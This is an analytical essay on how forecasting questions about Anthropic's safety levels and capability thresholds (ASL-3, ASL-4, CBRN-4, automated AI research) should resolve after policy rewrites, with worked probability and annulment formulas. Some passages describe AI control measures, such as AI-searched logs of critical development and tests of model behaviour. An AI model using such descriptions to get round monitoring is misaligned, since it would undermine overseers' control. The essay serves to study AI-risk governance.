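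The older usage has survived anyway. Anthropic's own May 2025 report discusses the security needed to protect "ASL-3 models". Mowshowitz's review of Claude Opus 4.5, *Claude Opus 4.5*, says the model "remains at ASL-3". Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* describes the ASLs as "general capability thresholds" and says a model is at ASL-3 once it has reached CBRN-3. Traders who read "ASL-3" as a property of a model were using the term as most people around them did.

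### Do the safeguards make a model ASL-3?

The argument for YES is that Anthropic created ASL-3 to bring stronger safeguards into use, and it began using them in May 2025. The glossary of version 2.2 supports this reading by defining the ASL-3 Standard as the safeguards required "when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". Anthropic couldn't give Opus 4 that certification. If "ASL-3" is defined by the current policy, the condition was met.

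Supporters of YES can add that waiting for an answer assumes one is coming, and Anthropic had set no date for it. The issue also matters outside the markets, because if a model becomes ASL-3 only when its developer says so, the developer can put off promises tied to that level. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that the company broke this promise when it released Opus 4. Anthropic responded that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to the post, the original promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing.

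The argument for waiting is that Anthropic considered the question and expressly declined to answer it, so a resolver who chooses YES attributes to the company a finding it refused to make. The 2023 policy also supports waiting. Anthropic wrote there that ASL-3 was meant to describe a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", whether or not safety features kept the model from using them. It also designed its tests to trigger at a somewhat lower level of ability than the one it was worried about, so that a model could set off the next level's measures before it was dangerous.

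In a footnote to Version 2.2, Anthropic warns that there may be "a substantial period" in which it adds the safeguards because it can't rule out the risk, even though its models are not demonstrably close to a threshold. In those cases, the safeguards are not proof that a model has the capability.

Taken literally, the YES argument has strange results. Anthropic's policy allowed it to put Claude Sonnet 4 behind the ASL-3 safeguards as well. If it had done so to avoid running two systems, Sonnet 4 would have counted as ASL-3 even though Anthropic had ruled out that it needed those safeguards.

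The reply in Mowshowitz's market is a little more careful than that, because it refers to precautions that Anthropic would "have to" deploy. That wording excludes Sonnet 4, since nothing would have obliged Anthropic to act. Opus 4 still qualifies, because the policy did oblige Anthropic to add the safeguards. But "have to" could mean either that the policy required the safeguards or that the model's abilities made them necessary, and the policy required them because Anthropic didn't know whether the model's abilities did. On the reply's reading, a model can become ASL-3 because the tests are poor and stop being ASL-3 when somebody runs better ones, with no change to the model, which is odd for a market whose title includes the word "dangerously".

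YES would therefore have been correct for a question about safeguards, but none of these markets was about safeguards. Waiting was clearly correct for cash's market and for Hedgehog's on misuse and autonomy. Mowshowitz's rules allowed him to resolve YES, and the test results and Kaplan's remarks gave that some support, but the safeguards alone didn't justify it. His case would have been stronger if he had said he thought the model had the capability, regardless of what Anthropic was prepared to announce.

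A later question, FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, avoids this dispute by resolving YES if Anthropic either formally states that a model has crossed one of the next thresholds or activates equivalent safeguards. With wording like this, all the traders in May 2025 would have had their answer on the day of the announcement. The drawback is that a YES doesn't show whether the developer found the model to be dangerous or merely couldn't rule that out.

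## What became of questions about ASL-4 after Anthropic's 2026 rewrite?

The Manifold user cash, whose ASL-3 market required an announcement "without hedging", ran a second market with the same rule for ASL-4. In January 2025, that market showed a 6% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-4 system by the end of the year, compared with 65% for ASL-3. Only nine traders had bet on the ASL-4 market.

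To explain ASL-4, cash quoted Anthropic's first policy, under which the level was "not yet defined" but would "likely involve qualitative escalations in catastrophic misuse potential and autonomy". The missing definition was only a limited problem because the market depended on Anthropic's own announcement. The company could hardly announce a level before defining it, so the lack of a definition mostly favoured NO. Anthropic announced no ASL-4 system in 2025, so under cash's rules the market had to resolve NO on January 1, 2026.

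Questions with later deadlines were in more trouble, because Anthropic never finished defining the level.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 gave question writers reason to expect a definition before anyone needed it. The company dropped the promise in spring 2025, less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic's main version history didn't explicitly mention the removal. (A correction to the post adds that a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did discuss it.)

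The post's broader complaint was that a commitment means little if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed that the company could change its policy at any time, because the board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as independent. The consultation requirement answers only part of the complaint, since outside forecasters can still miss a change that everyone at the company has agreed to.

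Anthropic also answered that its policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. This was true, but the policy did not define the safeguards that ASL-4 required. The thresholds were enough for Anthropic to rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. But someone resolving a question about whether a model was running behind ASL-4 safeguards could not have looked up what those safeguards were. Version 2.2 of the policy stayed in force until the February 2026 rewrite, so Anthropic retired ASL-4 without having defined its safeguards.

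### Three questions with few forecasters

In its post on the rewrite, Anthropic describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company would add certain safeguards if a model had a certain capability. A question on ASL-4 could be about either the capability or the safeguards. On Metaculus, the Risk Threshold Forecasting community opened one question on ASL-4 itself in mid-2025, and two more about capabilities alone, one on CBRN-4 and one on the two AI research levels (Metaculus, *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached*, 2025). Manifold ran a copy of the ASL-4 question.

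| What Anthropic would have to report | Forecast in late 2025 | Participants | Closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-4 (Manifold's copy) | 50% before the first half of 2028 | 5 traders | 2030 |
| CBRN-4 | October 16, 2027 | 3 forecasters | January 2036 |
| AI R&D-4 | August 14, 2027 | 2 forecasters | January 2041 |
| AI R&D-5 | February 22, 2028 | 2 forecasters | January 2041 |

These numbers reflect the opinions of a handful of people. On Manifold, the price for reaching ASL-4 before July 2028 was 48%, lower than the 50% for reaching it before January 2028. The two prices are inconsistent, since anything that happens before January also happens before July. In a busier market, traders would have corrected the error for an easy profit.

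The ASL-4 question's background text, as Manifold reproduces it, also misdates the thresholds that might lead Anthropic to classify a model as ASL-4. It dates CBRN-4, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 to the October 2024 policy update, but Anthropic added CBRN-4 and split its AI research threshold only in March 2025. A resolver who checked the October 2024 edition would not find those thresholds there.

The same text includes a warning that AI R&D-4 might not require ASL-4 protections on its own. This was correct, because version 2.1 tied AI R&D-4 to ASL-3 security. Even before the rewrite, Anthropic could have reported reaching AI R&D-4 without anything reaching ASL-4, so the AI R&D-4 forecast was a poor proxy for the ASL-4 one.

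A search found no record that anyone has edited or resolved the three Metaculus questions since February 2026, and the CBRN-4 and AI research questions had no comments in late 2025. If nobody intervenes, they could stay open for years, because a question about a date has to wait until its closing date. A yes-or-no question about a label that a developer has dropped resolves NO at its deadline, usually within a year or two. If Anthropic never uses the term CBRN-4 again, someone resolving that question literally would have to conclude in January 2036 that the event had not happened. Readers of that result would think that no Anthropic model had been able to help state weapons programmes during the previous decade.

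### From CBRN-4 to novel weapons

The best way to keep these questions usable is to find the new threshold that matches each old one. This works only if we can infer whether a model has crossed one threshold from whether it has crossed the other.

CBRN-4 was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes with relevant expert teams. A model could do this by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes or dramatically lowering technical barriers. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in March 2025 that Anthropic would add new security protections before releasing such a model.

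The closest current threshold, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-2, covers novel chemical and biological weapons. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains these terms in footnotes to version 3.4. The team might have millions of dollars and help from people with recent PhDs from top programmes. The specialists number in the hundreds, and the weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. "Otherwise" refers to a world in which the best available AI models date from 2023.

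A model can cross CBRN-4 without crossing CB-2. If it greatly speeds up a state's production of a known chemical weapon, it meets the description of CBRN-4 but not CB-2, because the weapon isn't novel. Help with a nuclear programme would have counted before February 2026 but doesn't now. A model can also give substantial help to a team of experts while being a poor substitute for the best specialist in the field.

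Crossing CB-2 implies crossing CBRN-4 much more strongly than the reverse. A model that can stand in for a world-leading specialist would almost certainly help a state programme with a moderate budget, although a state that already employs such a specialist might gain little. If Anthropic announces that a model has crossed CB-2, a resolver therefore has good reason to resolve the CBRN-4 question YES. But as long as Anthropic says its models are below CB-2, the resolver learns little about CBRN-4.

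Comparing safeguards doesn't help to match the two. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections" to a wider range of uses. If Anthropic announced that it had crossed this threshold, it would probably mention ASL-3 and not ASL-4, so a resolver searching the announcement for ASL-4 would find the wrong number. In the same table, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". A hurried reader could easily mistake SL4 for ASL-4, but it belongs to a separate scale for protecting models against theft.

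### From two research levels to one threshold

The research thresholds are harder to match because Anthropic replaced two levels with one threshold. A company meets it if its models could replace all of its research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI could double the pace of progress.

To reach AI R&D-4, a model had to be able to do a junior researcher's whole job. A model that can replace the entire research staff can do that job, so any model that meets the replacement test also reaches AI R&D-4. But a model can reach AI R&D-4 without meeting the replacement test, because a company that automates its junior jobs may still need senior researchers to choose what to work on.

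A company could double its pace of progress without reaching AI R&D-4. A model might make experienced researchers several times faster but still need them to check its work and step in when it gets stuck. The company might then progress twice as fast even if the model couldn't do any job alone. It can therefore meet the current threshold, which Anthropic treats as the more serious one, without having reached the level that Anthropic's old policy put below it.

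The doubling test in version 3.4 comes from AI R&D-5, so the two thresholds match closely, but not perfectly. AI R&D-5 described something a model could do, whereas version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic expect the doubling and that automation be a plausible cause. This makes the new threshold easier to meet in one respect. However, a doubling that only offsets a slowdown arguably counted under AI R&D-5 and no longer does, which makes the new threshold harder to meet in that case.

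A model that could replace all research staff would probably also reach AI R&D-5, since a company can run many copies of it at once. It might not if it cost five times as much as human researchers, because a company with a fixed budget could then afford only a fifth as much research labour. A shortage of computing power for experiments might also limit progress, whatever the model cost.

| Old threshold | Current threshold | Does old imply new? | Does new imply old? |
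|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | No | Almost always |
| AI R&D-4 | Replacing all research staff | No | Yes |
| AI R&D-4 | Doubling the pace of progress | No | No |
| AI R&D-5 | Replacing all research staff | No | Probably |
| AI R&D-5 | Doubling the pace of progress | Usually | Only if the doubling is real and AI causes it |

### What Anthropic told investors

The first serious test of these matches came in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its automated R&D threshold. The announcement appeared in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 10.

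Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the November 10 version, it had determined that the threshold was met. Two press accounts, both second-hand, agree with the passages Zinner quotes. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the November 2 version, notes that Anthropic had not identified any current model as exceeding the threshold. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays Gizmodo, reports that the filing changed a week later to say the threshold had already been met.

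Zinner also noticed that the November 10 version no longer contained the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." A resolver shouldn't take the deletion to mean that Anthropic had now designated one, because the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, contradicts that. Anthropic may have cut the sentence because it read awkwardly next to the new determination.

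Anthropic's choice to disclose the determination in a prospectus may also have affected the timing. The offering could raise up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Companies describe risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't complain later that nobody warned them, so they have a reason to disclose a threshold early. In a system card for a new product, companies are more tempted to reassure. This doesn't make the determination insincere, but Anthropic might have waited longer if it had been writing only for customers. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who checked only those places would have missed the determination.

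In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97, just under the threshold. METR said it was plausible that the threshold had been crossed by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic thought it probably had not been.

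Anthropic's November determination is about what the company expects, so it doesn't depend on such measurements. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much they will speed up its research, or when. Some of the forecasts behind it are confidential. A resolver can therefore confirm that Anthropic made the statement, which is enough for a question that resolves on what Anthropic reports, but has almost no way to check whether the statement is right.

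### A company or a model?

Anthropic's policy is inconsistent about whether a model or a company crosses this threshold. In version 3.4, the description begins with "AI systems that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" research, which sounds like a property of models. But the test for doubling concerns the pace of progress as a whole. Later in the document, Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if the company concludes that "it crosses the threshold", which again applies the threshold to a single model.

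Some of Anthropic's obligations depend on the answer. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version and let that reviewer comment publicly. Anthropic has declared that it has met the threshold but has not named a model, so it is unclear whether this duty now applies.

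Another commitment covers highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed until it can. A determination based on future models seems to come close to triggering this commitment. But the condition about competitors is hard to meet, and Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

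### How the older questions would treat the filing

None of the 2025 questions has a rule for handling a finding about a company. A resolver could read each question literally or accept the closest current threshold in place of the old one.

| Question | Literal reading | With the closest current threshold |
|---|---|---|
| cash's wording, if someone reused it for 2026 | NO, because Anthropic named no ASL-4 system | Still NO, because it named no system at all |
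| Date of ASL-4 | Hasn't happened | Arguably November 10, 2026 |
| Date of CBRN-4 | Hasn't happened | Hasn't happened, because the determination isn't about weapons |
| Date of AI R&D-4 | Hasn't happened | Weak case for November 10, 2026 |
| Date of AI R&D-5 | Hasn't happened | Best case for November 10, 2026 |

The better decision is to leave the Metaculus question on AI R&D-5 open, since it is about when Anthropic will first report that "an AI system" has reached that level. The argument for resolving it is that the level's successor describes AI systems and Anthropic has determined that the description has been met, so some AI system must have reached the level. This might have worked if Anthropic had pointed to its current models in combination, but it specifically didn't, and a system that doesn't exist yet can't have reached the level.

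AI R&D-4 has an extra complication, because the question covers a system that has "reached or surpassed" the level. If the resolver accepted the filing for level 5, only the numbering would support counting level 4 as surpassed too, because doubling the pace of progress doesn't imply that a model can do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic last made a formal finding on AI R&D-4 in February 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it.

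The case for YES is stronger on the ASL-4 question. Manifold's version refers traders to the Metaculus criteria but adds that these "closely track the intuitive spirit of the question". A creator who took that seriously could argue that Anthropic has just declared its most serious research threshold met, and that traders in 2025 would have called this ASL-4. The phrase "As reported by Anthropic" also doesn't mention a model. Others could argue for NO because the title refers to reaching a level that Anthropic no longer has, and because a company's expectations are very different from what the background describes. Annulling the question would be easier to defend than resolving it YES or NO.

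The choice would change how accurate the forecasts look. If November 10, 2026 counts as the date for the AI research levels, the two forecasters' dates were about 9 months too late for AI R&D-4 and 15 months too late for AI R&D-5. Manifold's traders had put only a 20% chance on ASL-4 before the first half of 2027. If the filing doesn't count, all of these forecasts could still prove right, but Anthropic may never again report on the levels they name.

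### FutureSearch's "ASL-4-equivalent" question

FutureSearch, a forecasting service, has a question that fits the current policy better. It resolves YES if, before May 21, 2027, Anthropic either formally and publicly states that a model has crossed CB-2, Cyber Tier 2 or the automated AI R&D threshold, or activates "equivalent next-tier safeguards". On November 25, 2026, FutureSearch put the probability of YES at 78%.

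Besides settling precautionary cases, the criteria fix other weaknesses of the 2025 questions. They use thresholds that Anthropic still uses, so a resolver doesn't have to find an equivalent for CBRN-4, and they don't require Anthropic to use the term ASL-4.

But a company-level determination still satisfies neither route. FutureSearch concludes that the November filing doesn't resolve the question, because Anthropic named no model and its recent system cards put current models below the threshold. It adds that Anthropic increasingly assesses AI research for the company as a whole, which makes a statement about one model less likely. Anthropic's next risk report, due around February 2027, must discuss whether "we" have crossed the relevant thresholds. The report could fully confirm the November determination and still not satisfy the first half of the criteria.

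FutureSearch therefore expects a YES mainly through safeguards, where the wording is weakest. ASL-3 was a package that Anthropic could activate and announce. For automated research, Anthropic's plans include ambitious "moonshot" security projects, central logs of all critical AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble, systematic tests of how its models behave, and better internal testing for jailbreaks. It could make progress on these for years without activating them on any particular day. Some also have target dates that don't depend on the threshold. FutureSearch cites January 1, 2027 for comprehensive monitoring. If Anthropic met that target, a resolver would have to decide whether it had activated next-tier safeguards or only completed a planned project on schedule.

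A harder case may already have arisen. At the end of November, Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reported that Anthropic was delaying its development of new models by six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company would review the delay in January and extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to safety work, planned to move more than 100 others, and was tightening security where it tests new models, all of which are stronger precautions than before. Amodei said the delay was not a response to known or suspected incidents. A resolver would still need to know whether it was a response to the threshold, and whether a slowdown counts as a safeguard.

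Two people could agree on everything Anthropic will do by May and still give forecasts nearly 30 points apart, if they disagree about how strictly the question will be resolved. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Anthropic will make a qualifying statement about a model by the deadline. For the total chance of a YES to reach 78%, the chance of a YES through safeguards in the remaining cases must be about 73%, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.725 = 0.78. If a stricter resolver would accept only half of those safeguards cases, the total falls to 49%. The 20% is invented, but any low figure gives a similar result.

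A YES would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that a model can replace a world-leading weapons specialist, that a model has become much better at cyberattacks, or that Anthropic has installed better monitoring of its own staff and software. Combining these outcomes makes sense for someone who only wants to know when Anthropic will enter its next tier of precautions. But the 78% is close to useless to someone worried about biological weapons, particularly as FutureSearch reports that errors of scientific judgement still keep Mythos 5.2 below CB-2.

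Changes to Anthropic's frameworks could also make this question hard to resolve, as they did with its predecessors. FutureSearch lists a change in Anthropic's terminology as one reason the question might resolve NO, and the cyber tiers come from a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic could revise independently. According to UA.News, Anthropic is already considering an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. The criteria allow for "equivalent" safeguards but not equivalent thresholds, so if the update renamed or split the automated R&D threshold before May, the resolver would again have to choose a successor.

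## How does the risk of a rewrite change the meaning of a forecast?

A forecaster who expects a developer to rewrite its framework is right to lower the probability of YES if the resolver would then answer with a literal NO. If the resolver would annul the question instead, the forecast would not be scored, so the forecaster can ignore the possibility of a rewrite unless its likelihood depends on whether the answer would otherwise have been YES or NO. Two people with the same beliefs about the developer can therefore give very different probabilities because they expect the resolver to act differently.

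### What a price means when bets are refunded

Suppose a YES share costs q and pays 1 if the question resolves YES. The buyer gains 1 − q on a YES, loses q on a NO, and gets the stake back if the question is annulled. The expected profit is

P(YES) × (1 − q) − P(NO) × q

Traders buy while this is positive and sell while it is negative, so the price should settle where it is zero:

q = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

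The chance of annulment cancels out, so the price is the probability of YES given that the question is not annulled. The market is therefore a bet on what happens if the framework survives, whether or not the market's creator intended that.

An invented question has an 18% chance of resolving YES, a 42% chance of resolving NO and a 40% chance of being annulled after a rewrite. Its price is 0.18 / 0.60 = 30%, so anyone who reads the price as the chance of a YES resolution overestimates that chance by 12 points. If half of the annulled cases would have met the old threshold, and every YES and NO is correct about the model, the chance that the model has the capability is 18% + 20% = 38%. Reading the price as the chance of the capability therefore gives a figure that is 8 points too low.

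The size of this second error follows a simple rule. If A is the chance of annulment and a is the share of annulled cases in which the model has the capability, then

P(capability) = q + A × (a − q)

In the example, the chance of the capability is 0.30 + 0.40 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.38. The price equals this chance only if the capability is as likely in annulled cases as in the others. At the same price of 30%, the chance would be 18% if none of the annulled cases involved the capability and 58% if all of them did.

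The same beliefs also produce different prices under different rules.

| What the resolver does after a rewrite | Fair price |
|---|---|
| Annuls the question | 30% |
| Resolves NO | 18% |
| Annuls half the time and resolves NO half the time | 22.5% |
| Judges the model by the old threshold | 38% |

A market's price can stay the same even as annulment becomes more likely. If the chance of annulment rose from 40% to 70% while the odds of YES to NO stayed at 3 to 7, the price would remain 30%, but the chance of a YES resolution would fall from 18% to 9%.

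The formula also holds on Metaculus, where nobody bets, because the site doesn't score annulled questions. With the invented numbers, a forecast of 30% earns an average Brier score of 0.210 when the question isn't annulled. A forecast of 38%, the chance of the capability, scores 0.216, and a forecast of 18% scores 0.224. Lower scores are better, so the scoring encourages people to enter 30%, even if readers would have preferred one of the other numbers.

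Real prices follow the formula less closely. Money in a market that is later annulled earns nothing while it is tied up, so some traders will stay away, and a market with few traders can stay mispriced for months. Manifold's rule that annulment also takes back the profits of people who sold early helps. Without it, a trader could buy YES, sell after good news about the model and keep the gain even if the question is never resolved.

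### How often do the rewrites come?

The chance of annulment depends first on how often developers rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic has the longest record. Counting versions 2.0 and 3.0 as full rewrites, it made two in the 2.8 years from September 19, 2023 to July 8, 2026, when version 3.4 took effect, or about 0.71 a year. If rewrites come at random at a constant rate r, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt), which gives a 49% chance of no rewrite in the next twelve months.

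Stopping the count on the day of a new edition makes the rate of rewrites slightly too high, because it leaves out the time since then without another rewrite. On November 12, 2026, Zinner found no entry on Anthropic's policy page later than the August risk report. Counting to that date gives two rewrites in 3.15 years, or about 0.64 a year, which raises the chance of no rewrite in twelve months to 53%. The chance of no rewrite is 28% over two years and 4% over five.

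Whether there were two rewrites is a matter of judgement. Anthropic calls only version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" in its changelog, and Williams and Freund also treat versions 2.0 to 2.2 as continuing the first edition. But version 2.0 changed what "ASL" meant, which was enough to spoil a question about it. Smaller revisions can do the same, and six of the eight revisions changed at least one capability threshold.

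| What counts as a rewrite | Number by November 12, 2026 | Rate per year | Chance of none in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0 only | 1 | 0.32 | 73% |
| Versions 2.0 and 3.0 | 2 | 0.64 | 53% |
| Any edition that changed a capability threshold | 6 | 1.91 | 15% |

The last row is the most relevant to forecasts about the automated research threshold, because Anthropic has changed that threshold four times since adding it in October 2024. The middle row is a better guide to whether a label will disappear altogether. A rewrite doesn't always lead resolvers to annul a question. If they annulled after only half of the full rewrites, the chance of annulment within a year would be about 27%.

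Two events are very little evidence. A standard 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 events, so the true chance of a year without a full rewrite could be from 10% to 93%. The 53% is a starting point that forecasters should readily revise when they have better evidence.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Anthropic published four revisions within five months of version 3.0, then none for the next four months. Several things now point to another revision. Anthropic wrote in version 3.4 that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the one for automated research, and that it expected its recommendations to evolve significantly. The company has since declared that threshold met, and its prospectus mentions possible policy updates, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying'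 Prospect of AI*.

A forecaster could reasonably put the chance of a threshold change in the next year well above what the two full rewrites suggest. A deadline a few months away calls for more caution. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces an intention, questions on whether it will act within three months almost always resolve NO. They were mostly thinking of governments and bodies such as the EU, though, and Anthropic has revised its policy much faster than that.

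### How unusual this much annulment would be

On most subjects, forecasters can ignore the risk that a question will be annulled. In autumn 2025, Bosse and colleagues had their software write 1,499 questions on subjects from court cases to hurricanes, all with answers due by the end of the year. In January 2026, three AI agents resolved each question, and a fourth broke ties. The agents annulled five questions, or 0.3%.

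That was too few, because the agents had caught only one of the three questions that the human checker annulled in the sample of 100. From that sample, the paper estimates a true annulment rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The paper compares this rate favourably with the 8% at Metaculus, but the interval includes 8%, and the questions last less than three months, which leaves their sources little time to change.

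If a question is priced at 30% and has an 8% chance of being annulled, the price can be at most 5.6 points below the chance of the underlying event. The gap would be that large only if the event happened in every annulled case. With a 40% chance of annulment, the gap can reach 28 points. Someone used to reading prices on elections or inflation will have had little reason to learn that the price can differ from the chance of the event in this way.

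Bosse and colleagues did not test how annulment affects scores, but based on their figures, two missed annulments in 100 questions can change an average Brier score by up to about 0.02. That is more than the difference between the study's best two AI forecasters, which scored 0.134 and 0.149. Their ranking is probably still correct, because both answered the same questions and a bad resolution would often move their scores in the same direction. A comparison between groups that had answered different questions would be less reliable.

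The three main agents would not have annulled any questions on their own. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to a bias against annulment in the underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, which tended to accept search results without checking that the question allowed the source. If a developer had dropped the label used in a question, an agent with that habit would probably find no report of the label and answer NO.

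### Why annulment may fall on the questions heading for YES

The price formula treats annulment as a fixed risk, but developers may be more likely to revise a threshold when a model gets close to it. The wording of a threshold hardly matters until a model is close enough for it to affect which safeguards the company must pay for. The company might then change the wording to avoid those costs, or because it finds, when first trying to apply the threshold, that the text is vague or describes the wrong danger.

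In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of required safeguards. Under that rule, if a model reached one threshold, Anthropic would review all the others, including those named in other forecasting questions.

Suppose there are 100 questions and the models would meet the old threshold in 40 of them. Developers revise the threshold before the question resolves in half of those 40, but in only a tenth of the other 60. That leaves 20 questions that resolve YES and 54 that resolve NO, so 27% of the resolved questions are YES. A forecaster who said 40% every time was right about the models but will look too alarmed, while one who said 27% will look well calibrated. A reader may conclude that experts exaggerate how fast dangerous capabilities arrive.

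Annulment can also skew a track record toward YES, as it did in the 2025 AI Digest survey, because questions can resolve YES before a rewrite but usually can't resolve NO that early. Which bias is larger depends on how soon after a question opens the rewrite comes and how many thresholds models have already passed, so always adjusting in the same direction won't correct a track record for annulment.

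Several documented revisions came when a model was close to the threshold:

- OpenAI replaced its CBRN category in April 2025, shortly after saying that its models were "on the cusp" of High.
- Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4 two weeks after saying that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult".
- It reworded the automated research threshold on April 2, 2026. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview came out the same month, and according to *Overview*, an outside summary of it, Anthropic judged the threshold not crossed but with less confidence than ever before.
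- It revised the novel weapons threshold on May 26. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.
- It reworded the automated research threshold again on July 8, a week before the date by which METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it.

This pattern is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic was revising its policy so often that coincidences were almost guaranteed. Any date between February 24 and July 8, 2026 falls within four weeks of an edition that changed a threshold. Models were also approaching several thresholds at once, so nearly any revision would have come when a model was close to one of them. Anthropic's stated reason for version 3.0 was what it had learned in more than two years of using the policy, which would have been a reason to rewrite it whatever its latest model could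 do.

Other cases go against the pattern. OpenAI kept its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in place while it tested GPT-6 Astra, then announced that the model had met it. Anthropic's automated research threshold is a twofold speedup in its progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* traces the estimates of that speedup from at least 1.5 times in one system card to about 1.7 in another and about 1.9 in METR's November report. Anthropic didn't change the threshold's wording during those weeks, and on November 10 it declared the threshold met.

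The persuasion category is an ambiguous case. OpenAI had rated o1-preview Medium for persuasion, and the next level might have been one model away or several years away when OpenAI dropped the category. With so few cases, some of them ambiguous, it is reasonable to suspect a selection effect, but nobody has shown that it exists. The suspicion should make forecasters unwilling to assume that annulled questions resemble the rest, though it doesn't justify a fixed correction.

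Revisions also make it harder to compare a developer's reports over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Findings of "not crossed" in two reports may therefore refer to different thresholds.

### Splitting the forecast into four steps

A forecaster can separate these risks by estimating them one at a time. A question on whether a developer will report that a model has reached a level normally resolves YES only if the model reaches the capability, the developer finds and reports it, the label still exists, and the resolver accepts the developer's wording. The forecaster should estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened.

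| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the capability before the deadline | 50% | 50% |
| The developer finds this and reports it in time | 80% | 40% |
| The label still exists | 60% | 24% |
| The resolver accepts the wording | 75% | 18% |

The chance of a YES resolution is 18%. To get a price, the forecaster also has to work out what happens in the other 82% of cases. Suppose the label has a 40% chance of disappearing regardless of what the model can do, and the resolver would then annul the question. The chance of annulment is then 40%, and the chance of NO is 42%. The price is 18/60, or 30%, as in the first example.

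But the chance of the capability is now 50%. The earlier figure of 38% assumed that every NO meant the model lacked the capability. Here, 12 points of the 42% are cases in which the model has the capability and the framework keeps the label, but the developer doesn't report the capability or the resolver rejects the wording. A price of 30% is therefore compatible with a 50% chance that the dangerous model exists.

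This also caps the price. Even if everyone were certain that a model would reach the capability, the price would rise only to 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. The missing 40 points would all reflect doubt about the developer and the resolver, but a reader might mistake them for doubt about the technology.

The gap widens if the label is less likely to survive when a model reaches the capability. Suppose it survives in 40% of those cases and 80% of the others. The total chance of annulment is still 40% and the chance of the capability is still 50%, but the chance of YES falls to 12% and the chance of NO rises to 48%, so the price drops to 20%. Three-quarters of the annulled cases would now involve a model with the capability.

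Even people with unusual access disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had reached its research threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that range, and it also requires automation to be a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report as showing that the threshold had already been crossed, but most of the researchers who worked on the question leaned toward thinking that the models of mid-July had not crossed it.

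A company can report meeting a threshold well after it does so. If METR's suspicion about July was right, almost four months passed before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, and a question with a September deadline would have resolved NO. Hints from the company help only a little with the timing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the co-founder Sam McCandlish, who on November 5 promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stands against its policy. The determination appeared in the prospectus five days later, so a forecaster waiting for the promised report would have been watching for the wrong document.

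The label survived that time, but a question that required Anthropic to name a model would still have failed at the last step.

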